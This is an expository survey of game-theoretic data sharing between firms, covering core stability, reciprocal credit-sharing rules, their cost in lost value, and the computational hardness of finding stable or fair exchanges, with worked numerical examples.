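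Payments between firms would also help. In the second loop, firm 3 gains 0.5 and could pay 0.3 to firm 1, which would leave firms 1, 2 and 3 with 0.175, 0.25 and 0.2. A swap between any two firms produces only 0.375 in total, which is no more than any pair already has. In *Data Sharing Markets*, Rasouli and Jordan (2021) prove a more general result for firms that trade whole datasets for money, when the cost of serving each recipient does not depend on who else receives the data. If each firm charges a buyer exactly what it costs to serve that buyer, sellers break even on every sale and can supply anyone who wants to buy, while buyers choose the combination of datasets that is worth most to them after paying. The outcome with the highest total utility is stable at these prices, whatever the shape of the payoffs.

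The core can also be empty when hospitals or countries pool patients and donors for kidney exchange, and those hospitals or countries may then keep their easily matched pairs for themselves. Csáji and Nguyen propose adding altruistic donors, who give a kidney without needing one for a relative. They show that stability could require many such donors in the worst case but only a few in realistic settings. A gift of data could likewise make the swap between firms 1 and 2 stable. Suppose a public body gave firm 3 data worth 0.125 to it, on condition that it stayed in the arrangement while firms 1 and 2 swapped. Firm 3 would then gain nothing by leaving with firm 2.

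### Which real costs break the guarantee

Fixed set-up costs are the most likely problem in practice. *The Economics of Data-Sharing* (Eustache, Brousseau and Toledano, 2025) draws on qualitative evidence from major European data-sharing ecosystems to identify six conditions that affect whether they are viable, including investment needs, integration complexity and security management. Much of this spending comes before any data is shared, although the study does not measure how costs change with the amount shared.

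If set-up costs are small, there is an exchange that no group of firms could leave with a large gain for every member. Suppose connecting to a partner costs 1 and all other costs are linear. If that 1 were instead spread evenly over the dataset, so that sharing half the data incurred half the connection cost, all costs would be linear and, with concave payoffs, a stable exchange would exist. Charging the real connection cost in that exchange lowers each firm's utility by at most 1 per partner, and it cannot raise what firms would get by leaving. With three firms, then, no breakaway group could make every member better off by more than 2. That amount is small if each firm gains 100 from the exchange, but large if each gains 3. With thirty firms the bound rises to 29, because each firm might have to connect to twenty-nine others.

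Some savings from serving several partners do not prevent a stable exchange from existing. Because a hospital cleans each record only once, its cleaning cost for two partners depends on the larger of the two shares, and that cost is convex. If it sends 60 per cent of its records to one partner and 40 per cent to the other, it cleans 60 per cent, whichever partner gets the larger share. If it sends each partner half, which is the average of those two arrangements, it cleans only 50 per cent.

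Limits on whom a firm may serve are a bigger problem than limits on how much it can send. An engineering team with 1,000 hours for data sharing can divide them between two partners, and this limit is consistent with the theorem. Under an exclusivity clause, the firm may give everything to either partner but can't give half to each, as the averaging argument requires. Firms that want a stable arrangement with several partners therefore have reason to avoid exclusive contracts, even if each contract looks attractive to the two firms that sign it.

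### Networks of two-way sharing

Many firms would sign separate agreements, each giving two firms full access to each other's data, rather than negotiate a table of fractions. Rasouli and Jordan model this as a network in which each link is one such agreement. Each firm in the model cares only about which partners it is linked to, which rules out any concern about what its rivals receive.

Rasouli and Jordan's test of stability is stricter than the core. In their test, a deviating group can form new links among its members and keep any links to outsiders it likes, whereas a blocking coalition in the core loses all its links to outsiders. The group also needs only one member to gain, as long as no member loses. So if all agreements are complete swaps, every network that passes their test is core-stable, but some core-stable networks fail it.

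Pairwise stability, an older test by Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky, covers changes to one link at a time. A network is pairwise stable if no firm wants to cut a link and no two unlinked firms want to add one. In the three-firm example, all three swaps pass this test even though the core is empty. When firms 1 and 2 are linked, firm 2 would like to replace firm 1 with firm 3, but it would not add firm 3 while keeping firm 1, because serving both is too expensive. The test doesn't cover this replacement because it requires cutting one link and adding another at the same time.

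A network can also be in the core without being pairwise stable. Suppose firm 1 gains 5 from its link with firm 2 and loses 1 on its link with firm 3, while firms 2 and 3 each gain 5 from firm 1 and nothing from each other. Firm 1 would like to drop firm 3 and keep firm 2. It can form a blocking coalition to do this only if firm 2 joins, and firm 2 would gain nothing by joining. The network is therefore core-stable, but it isn't pairwise stable, because firm 1 can cut its link with firm 3 on its own. The core suits a pool whose members lose access to all of it when they leave. Where each pair of firms has its own contract, a test that lets firms end one agreement and keep the rest is more realistic.

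A strongly stable network does not always exist either, but Rasouli and Jordan prove that one does if two conditions hold. First, all the firms must rank possible partners in the same order. Second, if adding one partner would make a firm worse off, adding any group of partners ranked no higher than that one must also make it worse off. Neither condition is stated in terms of concave payoffs or convex costs.

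The proof builds the network directly. The top-ranked firm goes down the list and offers each other firm a link, unless that link would make the top-ranked firm worse off. Each firm accepts unless the link would make it worse off. The second firm then does the same with every firm below it, and so on. With ten firms, there are at most 45 links to consider. If each firm could serve only one partner and all of them ranked firm 1 first, firm 2 second and firm 3 third, firms 1 and 2 would link up. Firm 3 would be left out and could not persuade either of them to switch.

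If all firms rank partners the same way, the circular preferences of the three-firm example cannot arise. A common ranking is plausible if firms care only about the quantity of data, as banks might when they pool records of a rare kind of fraud, because they would all rank partners by dataset size. It is much less plausible when firms serve different populations. For example, a retailer that lacks urban customers and one that lacks rural customers will disagree about which partner is best.

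The second condition allows for a fixed cost per partner but can fail when one fixed cost covers several partners. Suppose a firm pays 8 to prepare a dataset, however many partners receive it, and each partner's data is worth 6 to the firm. The firm would lose 2 with one link and gain 4 with two. Three such firms would reject every link if they considered each one separately, although all three would gain if they all linked with one another.

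## Fair exchange as equal value given and received

Full exchange is stable when firms lose nothing by sharing, but a firm that gives far more value than it gets back may still object. Akrami et al. and Bhaskara et al. therefore look for exchanges in which each firm receives as much value as it gives. This requires a rule for deciding how much of one firm's gain came from another's data.

### Dividing the credit

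When firm j receives data from several donors, donor i's credit share, written ψ_ij, is the part of firm j's payoff that the rule assigns to donor i. Akrami and colleagues accept any continuous rule that meets three conditions:

- **Normalization:** a donor that gives nothing gets no credit.
- **Monotonicity:** a donor's credit never falls when it gives more.
- **Efficiency:** the credits of all of firm j's donors add up to firm j's payoff.

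The Shapley share is the best-known rule of this kind. Imagine the donors arriving one at a time in random order. Each gets credit for what its data adds on arrival, averaged over all possible orders. With m donors, this works out as

ψ_ij = (1/m) × the sum, over all groups S of the other donors, of [u_j(S with i) − u_j(S)] / C(m − 1, |S|),

where u_j(S) is firm j's payoff from the data of group S alone, and C(m − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size.

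Suppose donors 1 and 2 hold identical data worth 5 to the recipient, and donor 3 holds different data that always adds 5. Donor 1 adds 5 if no one else has arrived, 5 if only donor 3 has, and nothing if donor 2 has. Its share under the formula is (5/1 + 5/2)/3 = 2.5. Donor 2 also gets 2.5 and donor 3 gets 5, so the shares add up to the full payoff of 10.

The proportional share is a simpler rule that divides the payoff by fixed weights, such as each dataset's value alone. All three donors would then get 3.33, so donor 3 would lose credit to the holders of duplicates. Without donor 3, donors 1 and 2 would get 2.5 each, so donor 3's arrival raises their credit even though their data adds no more than before. Bhaskara and colleagues consider the Shapley share the better measure of contribution here, but use proportional shares in some results because they are easier to compute with. However,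 a firm can increase its total Shapley share by registering copies of its data under other names. If donor 1 registered a subsidiary holding another copy, three firms would split the 5, and donor 1 and its subsidiary would together collect 3.33 instead of 2.5.

An exchange is reciprocal if every firm's total credit equals its own payoff:

the sum of ψ_ij over all recipients j = u_i, for every firm i.

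A firm's surplus is the value it gives minus the value it gets. Every unit of payoff a firm receives is credited to the firms that provided it, so the surpluses add up to zero. If no firm may give more than it gets, every firm must therefore give exactly as much as it gets. Exchanges between two firms need not balance, since A can help B, B can help C and C can help A.

### Two firms with unequal data

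Suppose firm A's full dataset is worth 0.6 to firm B, B's is worth 0.3 to A, and payoffs are linear. Each firm receives data from only one donor, so there is no credit to divide among donors. The exchange is reciprocal whenever B gives twice as large a share of its data as A does.

| Exchange | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total | Reciprocal | Core-stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
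| A gives 25%, B gives 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| A gives 50%, B gives 100% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Full exchange | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | No | Yes |

When A gives half its data and B gives all of its own, A already has all the data it could get, so it will not join B in any other arrangement. This is the only exchange between them that is both reciprocal and stable, but it produces 0.3 less value than their data could, a loss of one third. B bears the whole loss, because A gets 0.3 whether it gives half its data or all of it. Reciprocity is therefore not worthwhile on these payoffs alone, since it makes B worse off and A no better off.

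The case for equal exchange has to be that A would otherwise refuse to share. Akrami and colleagues cite research finding that a lack of reciprocity hinders the sharing of public-health and scientific data, and they note that hospitals may hold back clinical-trial data if they doubt they will get the same access in return. If A would walk away from a lopsided deal, the reciprocal exchange produces 0.6 instead of nothing. But this is evidence that organisations want something back, not that they want equal value, since a hospital that asks for the same access to data is, if anything, asking for equal quantity.

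The cost of sharing data could also justify holding some back. If it cost A 0.4 to give everything and 0.2 to give half, A would lose 0.1 in a full exchange and gain 0.1 in the reciprocal one. But A would gain as long as it gave less than three quarters of its data. The cost is therefore a reason to give less than everything, but not to give exactly half.

If the firms can use money, B could pay A for the other half. Any payment between 0 and 0.3 would leave both better off than the reciprocal exchange. Bhaskara and colleagues extend their model to include such payments. Within set budgets, their clearinghouse compensates firms that give more value than they receive and charges firms that receive more. They point out that the total can then be much larger.

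Reciprocity, unlike core stability, also depends on the units used to measure gains, because it compares A's gain with B's. Stability compares a firm's payoff only with what the same firm could get elsewhere. If the intermediary put the value of A's data to B at 0.3 instead of 0.6, full exchange would count as reciprocal, even though nothing about the firms had changed. Two retailers might both measure their gains in dollars, but if two hospitals predict different diseases, there is no obvious way to convert one's gain in accuracy into the other's.

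The equal-value condition is hardest on a firm whose data is no use to anyone. Because the firm gives nothing of value, a reciprocal exchange must leave it with no gain, even when others could help it without losing anything themselves. A new hospital with few patients may be in roughly this position, and it may also need the data most.

### Why a fair and stable exchange always exists

Akrami and colleagues prove that when sharing is free, at least one exchange is both reciprocal and core-stable. The theorem holds for any number of firms, any continuous payoffs that never fall with more data, and any credit rule that meets their conditions. Payoffs need not be concave, and datasets can be substitutes or complements.

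Two simpler approaches fail because fixing one condition can break the other. The first starts from a fair exchange and improves the payoffs of a group that wants to leave, but this may change the credit that outsiders earn and make the exchange unfair to them. The second starts from full exchange and trims whatever earns too much credit, which can destroy stability. In an example from Akrami and Chaudhury, firms 1 and 2 want the same kind of information, which each can get from the other or from firm 3, and firm 3 wants nothing. Firms 1 and 2 each have a payoff equal to the larger of the two shares they receive. In a full exchange, they get 1 each, and firm 3 earns half the credit for both payoffs but receives nothing. If firm 3 stops giving, firms 1 and 2 earn all the credit for each other's payoffs, and the exchange becomes reciprocal without any loss of value. But if they also halve what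 they give each other, each gets 0.5 and earns 0.5. The exchange is still reciprocal, but it is unstable because both firms would rather go back to swapping everything.

The proof avoids this by considering only stable exchanges as it adjusts for fairness. It uses the earlier rule that, when sharing is free, an exchange is core-stable if the arrows showing who withholds data from whom form no loop. In the reciprocal exchange between A and B, the only arrow runs from A to B, so there is no loop.

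The adjustment uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, under which any continuous rule that maps a closed, bounded, convex set into itself leaves at least one point where it is. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. The stable exchanges do not form a convex set. It is stable for A to give everything and B nothing, or for B to give everything and A nothing. If each gives half, which is the midpoint of these two exchanges, both would prefer a full swap, so the midpoint is not stable.

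Akrami and colleagues therefore work with a smaller set and change the scale. For every loop of firms, they multiply together the shares that each firm withholds from the next, 1 − x_ij, and require the product to be at most α^n, where n is the number of firms and α is a small number. In every loop, at least one firm must then give the next at least 1 − α of its data. With α small enough, no group can leave and raise every member's payoff by more than a chosen tolerance ε. They then replace each share x_ij with

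z_ij = log(1/(1 − x_ij)).

Limits on products become limits on sums, and the allowed values of z, capped at some large number, form a convex set.

The adjustment rule lowers z_ij if firm i has a larger surplus than firm j, so that i gives j less, and raises z_ij if i has the smaller surplus. The size of each change depends on the gap between the surpluses and on how much room is left inside the set. By Brouwer's theorem, there is an exchange that the rule leaves unchanged.

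In that exchange, every surplus must be zero. Suppose some firms had a positive surplus. Together they would give outsiders more value than they received from them, so some firm i among them would be earning credit from an outsider j. The rule would reduce what i gives j unless this broke the limit on some loop. That loop leads from j back to i, which has a larger surplus than j, so some firm on the way must be giving to another with a larger surplus than its own. The rule would increase what that firm gives. Either way, the rule would change the exchange, so the exchange could not have been a fixed point.

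This argument produces an exchange that is exactly reciprocal and almost stable. Repeating it with successively smaller tolerances gives a sequence of exchanges with a limit that is both exactly reciprocal and exactly stable. For firms A and B with α = 0.1, the reciprocal exchanges in the set have A giving between 49 and 50 per cent of its data and B giving twice that percentage of its own. As α shrinks, these shares approach 50 per cent for A and 100 per cent for B.

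### Must a breakaway group also trade fairly?

Bhaskara and colleagues reach a similar result using lotteries. In their main model, a firm receives whole datasets at random, and the value it gives and receives must balance on average. Firms A and B could not balance a swap of whole datasets without a lottery, but if A always gets B's dataset and B gets A's half the time, each receives an average value of 0.3.

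They prove that a balanced exchange always exists in the approximate core, meaning that no group can raise every member's average payoff by more than ε through a balanced exchange of its own. A mixture of balanced lotteries is itself balanced, so they can average the exchanges of smaller groups and apply a result of Scarf's. Akrami and colleagues cannot use this method because it rules out only breakaway exchanges that satisfy the same constraints as the main one, and they want to rule out unfair breakaway exchanges as well.

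The difference can determine which exchanges count as stable. Suppose there is also a firm C, and that B and C each value the other's data at 0.4. A and C have no useful data for each other, and the values of different datasets add up.

| Exchange | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C swap everything, A takes no part | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A and B leave and swap everything | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B and C swap everything, B also gives A everything, A gives B half | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

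The swap between B and C is reciprocal. It is also stable if breakaway groups must trade fairly, because A and B could get at most 0.3 each from a balanced trade and B already has 0.4. If breakaway groups may trade on any terms, the swap is unstable, because A and B would both be better off leaving and swapping everything. The last exchange in the table is reciprocal and stable under both tests. The stricter test, which allows any terms, rules out an outcome here that excludes A for no good reason.

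There is still an argument for the fair-trading rule. In the breakaway swap, A gives 0.6 of value and receives 0.3. If A would refuse such a deal inside the exchange, it has no obvious reason to accept one outside. If firms accept lopsided deals, full exchange is already stable and reciprocity is unnecessary. This argument is convincing if the firms themselves demand fairness, but much less so if fairness is only a platform's condition for membership.

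Akrami and colleagues' theorem covers both cases, because an exchange that is stable against every breakaway is also stable against fair ones. As long as firms lose nothing by sharing data, there seems to be little reason to settle for stability against fair breakaways only.

### What fairness and stability cost together

Neither existence theorem guarantees that the exchange will produce much value, and Bhaskara and colleagues construct a case in which it produces very little. In their example, 103 firms form a chain in which firm 2 can supply one unit of data to firm 1, firm 3 can supply one unit to firm 2, and so on up to firm 103. Firms 1 and 103 can also supply each other with 100 units. A firm's payoff is the square root of the amount it receives, and donors share credit in proportion to the amounts they give.

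In one balanced exchange, every firm but the last receives one unit from the next firm in the chain, and the last, firm 103, receives firm 1's hundred units one time in ten. Every firm's payoff averages 1, for a total of 103. But firms 1 and 103 can leave and swap their large datasets for a payoff of 10 each, so a stable exchange has to give both of them at least 10. Firm 1 must therefore receive firm 103's data nearly all the time. Firm 2's single unit adds little to that data, so firm 2 earns a credit of only about 0.1. It can then receive only a little from firm 3, which earns little in turn. The same holds for each later firm in the chain, so the total payoff in a stable exchange cannot exceed about 40.

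Full exchange would produce about 121 and would be stable. Requiring both fairness and stability destroys most of that value. With n firms, the loss can be a factor that grows like the square root of n. For Shapley shares, Bhaskara and colleagues show that the total can fall to about half that of the best balanced exchange, but they leave open whether it can fall further.

They also suggest a compromise: choosing at random between the balanced exchange with the highest total and a stable one. If each is equally likely, the firms keep at least half of the highest total, and no fair breakaway can more than double every member's payoff. That may not be much protection, since an equal mix in the chain would give firms 1 and 103 about 5.5 each, and they could still get 10 by leaving.

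The example was built to produce losses on this scale, so they may not be typical. In a simulation with 20 routes on part of Manhattan's road network, Bhaskara and colleagues ignored stability and looked for a balanced exchange with a high total. Finding the best such exchange is computationally hard, so they used an approximate method. On average, the exchanges it found had 1.8 times the total of the best set of trades between separate pairs.

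### Hiding data or tasks

A firm may gain by hiding data or tasks from the clearinghouse. In the chain, firm 103 could pretend to have nothing for firm 102. This would break the chain, and any method that doesn't waste possible trades would have to let firms 1 and 103 swap their large datasets. Firm 103's payoff would rise from 1 to 10. The only way to remove this incentive is to give the two firms 10 from the start, with the same loss to everyone else. Bhaskara and colleagues conclude that a strategyproof method, under which no firm gains by hiding data or tasks, can also lose a factor that grows like the square root of n.

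They do offer a strategyproof method. For every loop in which each firm supplies the next, it finds the equal gain that all members could receive, which is the value of the least useful dataset in the loop. It carries out the trade with the largest equal gain, removes those firms and repeats. Hiding data or tasks never helps a firm, because it can only make the firm's own loops less attractive. But each firm trades in only one loop. With firms A, B and C, the method would choose the swap between B and C, worth 0.4 to each, and leave A with nobody to trade with. The total gain would be 0.8, although a reciprocal and stable exchange worth 1.4 exists.

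The guarantee also relies on Bhaskara and colleagues' assumption that a firm gets no benefit from a task it did not report, because the clearinghouse returns only the models it was asked to improve. This makes sense if the firm leaves out a whole task, but it does not cover a firm that reports the task and understates what better accuracy is worth. If B said that A's data was worth 0.3 to it instead of 0.6, the method would give B all of A's data, and B's true gain would double from 0.3 to 0.6.

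### Equal quantity and equal percentage gain

Equal value is only one idea of a fair exchange. Firms could instead swap equal numbers of records, as in the contracts of Hakim and colleagues, or aim for the same percentage gain in profit. Suppose A has 3,000 records and B has 1,000. Before the exchange, A earns a profit of 3 and B earns 6, in the same units as the payoffs. If B gives all its records, A must give a different amount under each of the three rules.

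| Rule | A gives | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value | 1,500 records | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Equal quantity | 1,000 records | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Equal percentage gain (10%) | 3,000 records | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Equal quantity is by far the easiest rule to apply, because nobody has to estimate payoffs, divide credit or compare one firm's gains with another's. But it counts a useless record the same as a valuable one, so a firm could meet its obligation with its least useful data. The rule therefore suits firms whose records are similar.

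Equal percentage gain does not require anyone to divide credit among donors either, and it gives firms with little to contribute the same percentage growth as the rest. However, the firms must agree on a starting point. In the example, the rule happens to produce a full exchange because B was twice as large as A. If B had started with a profit of 2, a 10 per cent gain would have been 0.2, and A would have given only 1,000 records. The rule therefore gives larger firms larger absolute gains, which a small competitor may consider unfair.

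Equal value takes account of usefulness and rewards contribution, but it needs the most information of the three. It requires every firm's payoff from many combinations of data, a common unit and an agreed credit rule. Firms that cannot supply all this may only be able to put equal quantity in a contract, even if it fits their idea of fairness less well.

### Adding sharing costs

The results available in 2025 left open whether data exchange could be both fair and stable when sharing data has a cost. Song and colleagues include sharing costs but do not require fairness, while Akrami and colleagues require fairness but assume that sharing has no cost. Akrami and Chaudhury, writing in November 2026, still leave out sharing costs and treat Song and colleagues' work as a different model.

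Reciprocity is hard to define when sharing data is costly. Total credit equals total payoff, but costs make total utility smaller than total payoff, so the firms' utilities cannot all equal the credit they earn. A definition that ignores costs and requires only that each firm's payoff equal its credit can conflict with stability, even for two firms with linear payoffs and costs.

Suppose giving all its data costs A 0.1 and B 0.35, while A's data is worth 0.6 to B and B's data is worth 0.3 to A. For each firm to receive as much value as it gives, B must share twice as large a fraction of its data as A. If A gives half and B gives everything, B gains 0.3 at a cost of 0.35, so it would rather leave. Smaller amounts in the same proportion also leave B with a loss. The only fair outcome B would accept is that neither firm shares anything, but both would prefer to share everything, which gives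 A a net gain of 0.2 and B 0.25, so no outcome in this example is both fair in this sense and stable.

Equalising what the firms have left after costs works better here. If B gives everything and A gives about 93 per cent, each ends up with roughly 0.21, and neither can do better without making the other worse off. With many firms, the definition would also have to specify how donors share responsibility for gains and costs. The existing proof would not carry over directly, because a firm that already receives everything could still gain by giving less. Stability would therefore no longer be guaranteed when the arrows form no loops.

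## How hard it is to find or check a stable exchange

A stable exchange always exists when payoffs are concave and sharing costs are convex, but a pool of firms still has to find one. Under other conditions, the pool may also have to determine whether one exists. Whoever proposes an exchange must check that no coalition would leave it. Song and colleagues prove that all three tasks are hard in general when sharing is costly.

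| Task | Payoffs and costs | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a stable exchange exists | Any shape | NP-hard |
| Check whether a given exchange is stable | Linear payoffs, convex costs | coNP-complete |
| Find a stable exchange | Concave payoffs, convex costs | PPAD-hard |

These labels describe how the work grows with the number of firms. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the time grows as the cube of the number of firms, doubling that number makes the method take eight times as long. If the time instead doubles with each added firm, adding ten firms makes the method take about a thousand times as long.

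### Deciding whether a stable exchange exists

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A standard example is 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, with conditions such as "p is true, or q is false, or r is true". Song and colleagues convert any such list into a group of firms that has a stable exchange exactly when some choice of values satisfies the list.

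The proof takes the three firms that have no stable exchange and connects one of them to a larger network, in which firms stand for the variables and the conditions. If some choice of values satisfies every condition, firms in the network can trade along a route that matches this choice. The connected firm earns far more there than its two original partners could offer, so it leaves them to swap with each other, and the result is stable. If no choice works, every possible route requires some firm to give away so much that it would do better not to trade. Nobody in the network trades, so the connected firm is left with its two original partners, and every arrangement among the three has a blocking coalition.

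A fast test for existence would therefore solve 3SAT fast, and with it every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The P versus NP question asks whether this is possible, and The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described it as unsolved on 28 November. Even so, an NP-hard problem may take less than exponential time. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites an October 2026 paper in which OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which says that 3SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

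### Checking a proposed exchange

Naming a blocking coalition and the exchange its members would prefer proves that an exchange is unstable. Proving stability means ruling out every coalition, and nobody knows a short way to do that in general. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof.

In Song and colleagues' construction, one firm gives all its data to everyone at no cost to itself. The other firms could each do slightly better by leaving it and trading among themselves, but only if their trades match a solution to a 3SAT problem. This example has linear payoffs and convex costs, which guarantee that a stable exchange exists, so checking whether a given exchange is stable is hard even when existence is certain.

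Sharing costs make the problem hard. When sharing is free, a simple elimination method can check whether a proposed exchange is stable. Starting with all the firms, it assumes that everyone in the group shares everything with one another, and removes any firm that would not gain compared with the proposed exchange. That firm would not gain in a smaller group either, since it would receive less data there. The method repeats this test on the remaining firms until it removes no more. If any firms are left, they all gain by sharing with one another and so block the exchange. If none are left, the exchange is stable. In the earlier example with payoffs of 8, 8 and 20, firm 3 drops out first because it already has everything, and firms 1 and 2 remain as the blocking pair. Ten firms need at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 comparisons. The method fails when there are sharing costs, because full sharing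 is no longer the best a group can do for all its members at once.

### Finding an exchange that must exist

Problems in PPAD always have a solution because they can be converted quickly into finding an end of a line in a certain kind of network. The network is made of one-way roads, with at most one road into each junction and one road out. It can therefore contain only separate lines and closed loops, so a line with a known start must also have an end. The task is to find another end, given one. But the network may have too many junctions to list, and it is described only by a short program that gives the neighbours of one junction at a time. Following the line always works but may take exponentially long, and nobody knows a shortcut that works in general. Cryptography provides some evidence that none exists. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions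 Fail* (2026) cites several papers that derive the hardness of PPAD from the assumed security of cryptographic problems.

Kintali, Poplawski and colleagues had already proved in *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems* (2009) that finding a point in the core of a balanced game is PPAD-complete. That left open whether the problem is easier for data exchanges, which are a special kind of balanced game. Song and colleagues show that it is not, with a proof that starts from a problem called fractional hypergraph matching.

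In that problem, people divide their time among groups of three, and each person ranks the groups open to them. A group can meet for any fraction of the time, as long as nobody's fractions add up to more than 1. A timetable is stable if every group has at least one member who spends all their time in groups they like at least as much as that one. A stable timetable always exists, but finding one is PPAD-hard.

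Song and colleagues build a data exchange in which the firms' trades represent such a timetable. A firm stands for each person and each group, and an extra firm sits between each group and its members. The extra firm's payoff is the smallest share it receives from the others, and its cost depends on the largest share it sends, so in a stable exchange all the shares around one group are nearly equal. This common share is the fraction of time the group meets. A firm that stands for a person faces a prohibitive cost if it gives away more than one full dataset in total, which represents the limit on that person's time.

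The values of the datasets encode the rankings. For example, a firm might value full access through its first, second and third choices at 200, 199 and 100. If it turns down a full exchange through its second choice, it must already have a value of at least 199, which requires getting at least 99 per cent of its data through its top two choices. A wider gap between the second and third values brings this closer to 100 per cent. So if a group, its middle firm and its three members cannot all gain by breaking away together, at least one member must already get nearly all its data through groups it likes at least as much. Since these coalitions have only five firms each, the problem stays PPAD-hard even if larger coalitions can never form.

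A stable arrangement always exists if groups can meet for a fraction of the time. If each group must meet full-time or not at all, there may be no stable arrangement, and deciding whether there is one is NP-complete. Csáji (2026), in *Finding Integral Stable Matchings is PPAD-Complete*, studies special families of groups in which a stable all-or-nothing arrangement always exists. Finding one is still PPAD-complete, even if no group has more than three members and nobody belongs to more than three groups.

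### The pivoting algorithm

Song and colleagues' algorithm for finding a stable exchange follows Scarf's constructive proof. It first divides utilities into small steps and lists the combinations that each coalition can reach by itself, such as 0.3 for firm 1 and 0.2 for firm 4. To test each combination, a standard optimisation routine checks whether some exchange between those firms gives each at least its specified utility, up to a small error.

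With n firms, the algorithm then looks for n entries that meet two conditions:

- **Balance:** the coalitions behind the entries form a balanced collection.
- **No blocking:** no entry on the full list gives all its members more than the lowest utility each of them has among the chosen entries.

The algorithm starts with a balanced set of entries and a set that meets the no-blocking condition, which differ by a single entry. It alternates between replacing an entry in one set and an entry in the other until the sets are the same. It then averages the exchanges that correspond to the entries in this shared set, using the balancing weights. As in the existence proof, each firm gets at least its lowest utility among those entries, so no coalition on the list can block the result by more than the rounding error.

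Each replacement in Scarf's algorithm determines the next, so the algorithm follows a single path, which is exponentially long in the worst case. But Csáji cites a proof that a suitable version of the algorithm is fast for two-sided matching, such as pairing applicants with positions.

Song and colleagues tested their version on the road-delay problem, using a New York street network and between 3 and 27 firms. They considered only coalitions of three, set the tolerance at 0.1 and ran 20 random cases of each size on a laptop. With 27 firms, the cheapest and most expensive cases were far apart:

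| Case | Entries on the list | Time to build the list | Time to pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 533 | 151 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Most expensive | 9,198 | 2 hours 44 minutes | 118 seconds |

Almost all the time went into working out what each coalition could achieve. Pivoting took 238 steps on average and never more than 1,434. Song and colleagues describe the growth in steps as linear in their introduction, but say in their results that it seems quadratic. Either would be far slower than exponential growth, but the experiment covered only nine sizes, up to 27 firms, so the evidence is limited.

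The tolerance is also less strict than it looks. Under the paper's settings, a route of five roads, the shortest allowed, starts with a total variance of about 0.28 on average, and a firm can never gain more than its starting variance. A coalition would therefore count as blocking only if it offered such a firm over a third of the most it could gain. The tolerance matters less for long routes, which have more variance to remove. The results also do not show whether four or more firms would want to leave together.

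### A fast method for fair exchange when datasets overlap

When sharing is free, full exchange is stable and needs no computation, but finding an exchange that is also reciprocal is harder. Akrami and colleagues gave a method for finding one when datasets overlap. It starts from full exchange and repeatedly adjusts the shares between firms with high and low surpluses. They proved that the method eventually gets as close to reciprocity as desired, but did not prove that it does so quickly.

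In November 2026, Akrami and Chaudhury found a fast algorithm for the same case. It returns an exactly core-stable exchange in which every firm's surplus is within a chosen tolerance of zero. They worked with an OpenAI model, ChatGPT 6.0 (Astra), to develop this algorithm and a hardness result for complementary data, then verified and simplified the proofs themselves.

The algorithm gives each donor a credit target for each recipient. A target never exceeds the credit the donor actually earns there, and each firm's targets as a donor always add up to the targets of the firms that give to it. If every credit came down to its target, the exchange would be reciprocal. The steps are:

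1. Start from full exchange, with every target at zero.
2. Find a loop of firms in which each one earns more credit from the next than its target. Raise all the targets around the loop by the same amount, until one of them reaches the actual credit. Repeat until no such loop remains.
3. Pick a firm whose remaining donors have all reached their targets there. When there are no loops, at least one such firm exists. Settle it by fixing the data it receives.
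4. Cut what the settled firms give to the unsettled ones until the settled firms' credits come down to their targets.
5. Settle another firm if possible. Otherwise return to step 2, and stop once every firm is settled.

For example, if firm A's full dataset is worth 0.6 to firm B, and B's is worth 0.3 to A, both targets rise to 0.3, the most credit B can earn. The algorithm settles A and halves what A gives, which lowers A's credit from 0.6 to 0.3. B still gives its full dataset, so the result is the reciprocal and stable exchange found earlier.

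Overlapping data can require a second round, as in the earlier example where firm 3 wants nothing and has the same data that firms 1 and 2 can give each other.

| Stage | Credit firms 1 and 2 each earn | Their targets | Credit firm 3 earns from each | Its targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exchange | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Raise targets around the loop | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cut firm 3's donations | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
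| Raise targets again | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In Akrami and Chaudhury's algorithm, a settled firm gives less only to firms not yet settled. In any coalition, the member that was settled first therefore still receives everything the others have and cannot gain by leaving. An algorithm that also cut what firms 1 and 2 give each other, to match the old targets, would end at the unstable swap of halves described earlier.

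Each round settles at least one firm, so ten firms need at most ten rounds. The number of credit estimates grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of firms, the required precision and how fast a donor's credit can change as the donor gives more.

### Why complementary data is harder

The algorithm works because, with overlapping data, one donor's cut never lowers another donor's credit. The cut may raise that credit above its target, but further cuts can correct this. With complementary data, a cut can push other donors' credit below their targets.

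Suppose a lender's payoff is 10 times the product of the fractions of income data and repayment histories it receives. At full exchange, each donor's Shapley share is 5. If the income donor's target is only 3, it can meet that target by giving 60 per cent of its data. But this lowers the payoff to 6 and both donors' Shapley shares to 3. If the other donor's target is 5, it falls 2 short and has no more data to give.

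Akrami and Chaudhury prove that finding a nearly reciprocal and nearly stable exchange is PPAD-hard for complementary data with Shapley shares, so no change to the algorithm is likely to solve this in general. Their proof uses a problem in which people contribute to public goods. Each person benefits from what certain others contribute and adds just enough to bring the total to 1, or nothing if the total has already reached 1. They encode this problem with one central firm that trades with many others. The central firm gets some of its gains only if every member of a particular group sends data, and the Shapley rule splits each such gain equally within the group. Fairness and stability together require each of the other firms to earn the same credit. A firm that already earns enough through the others' contributions adds no more of its own, while each remaining firm adds enough to make up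 its shortfall.

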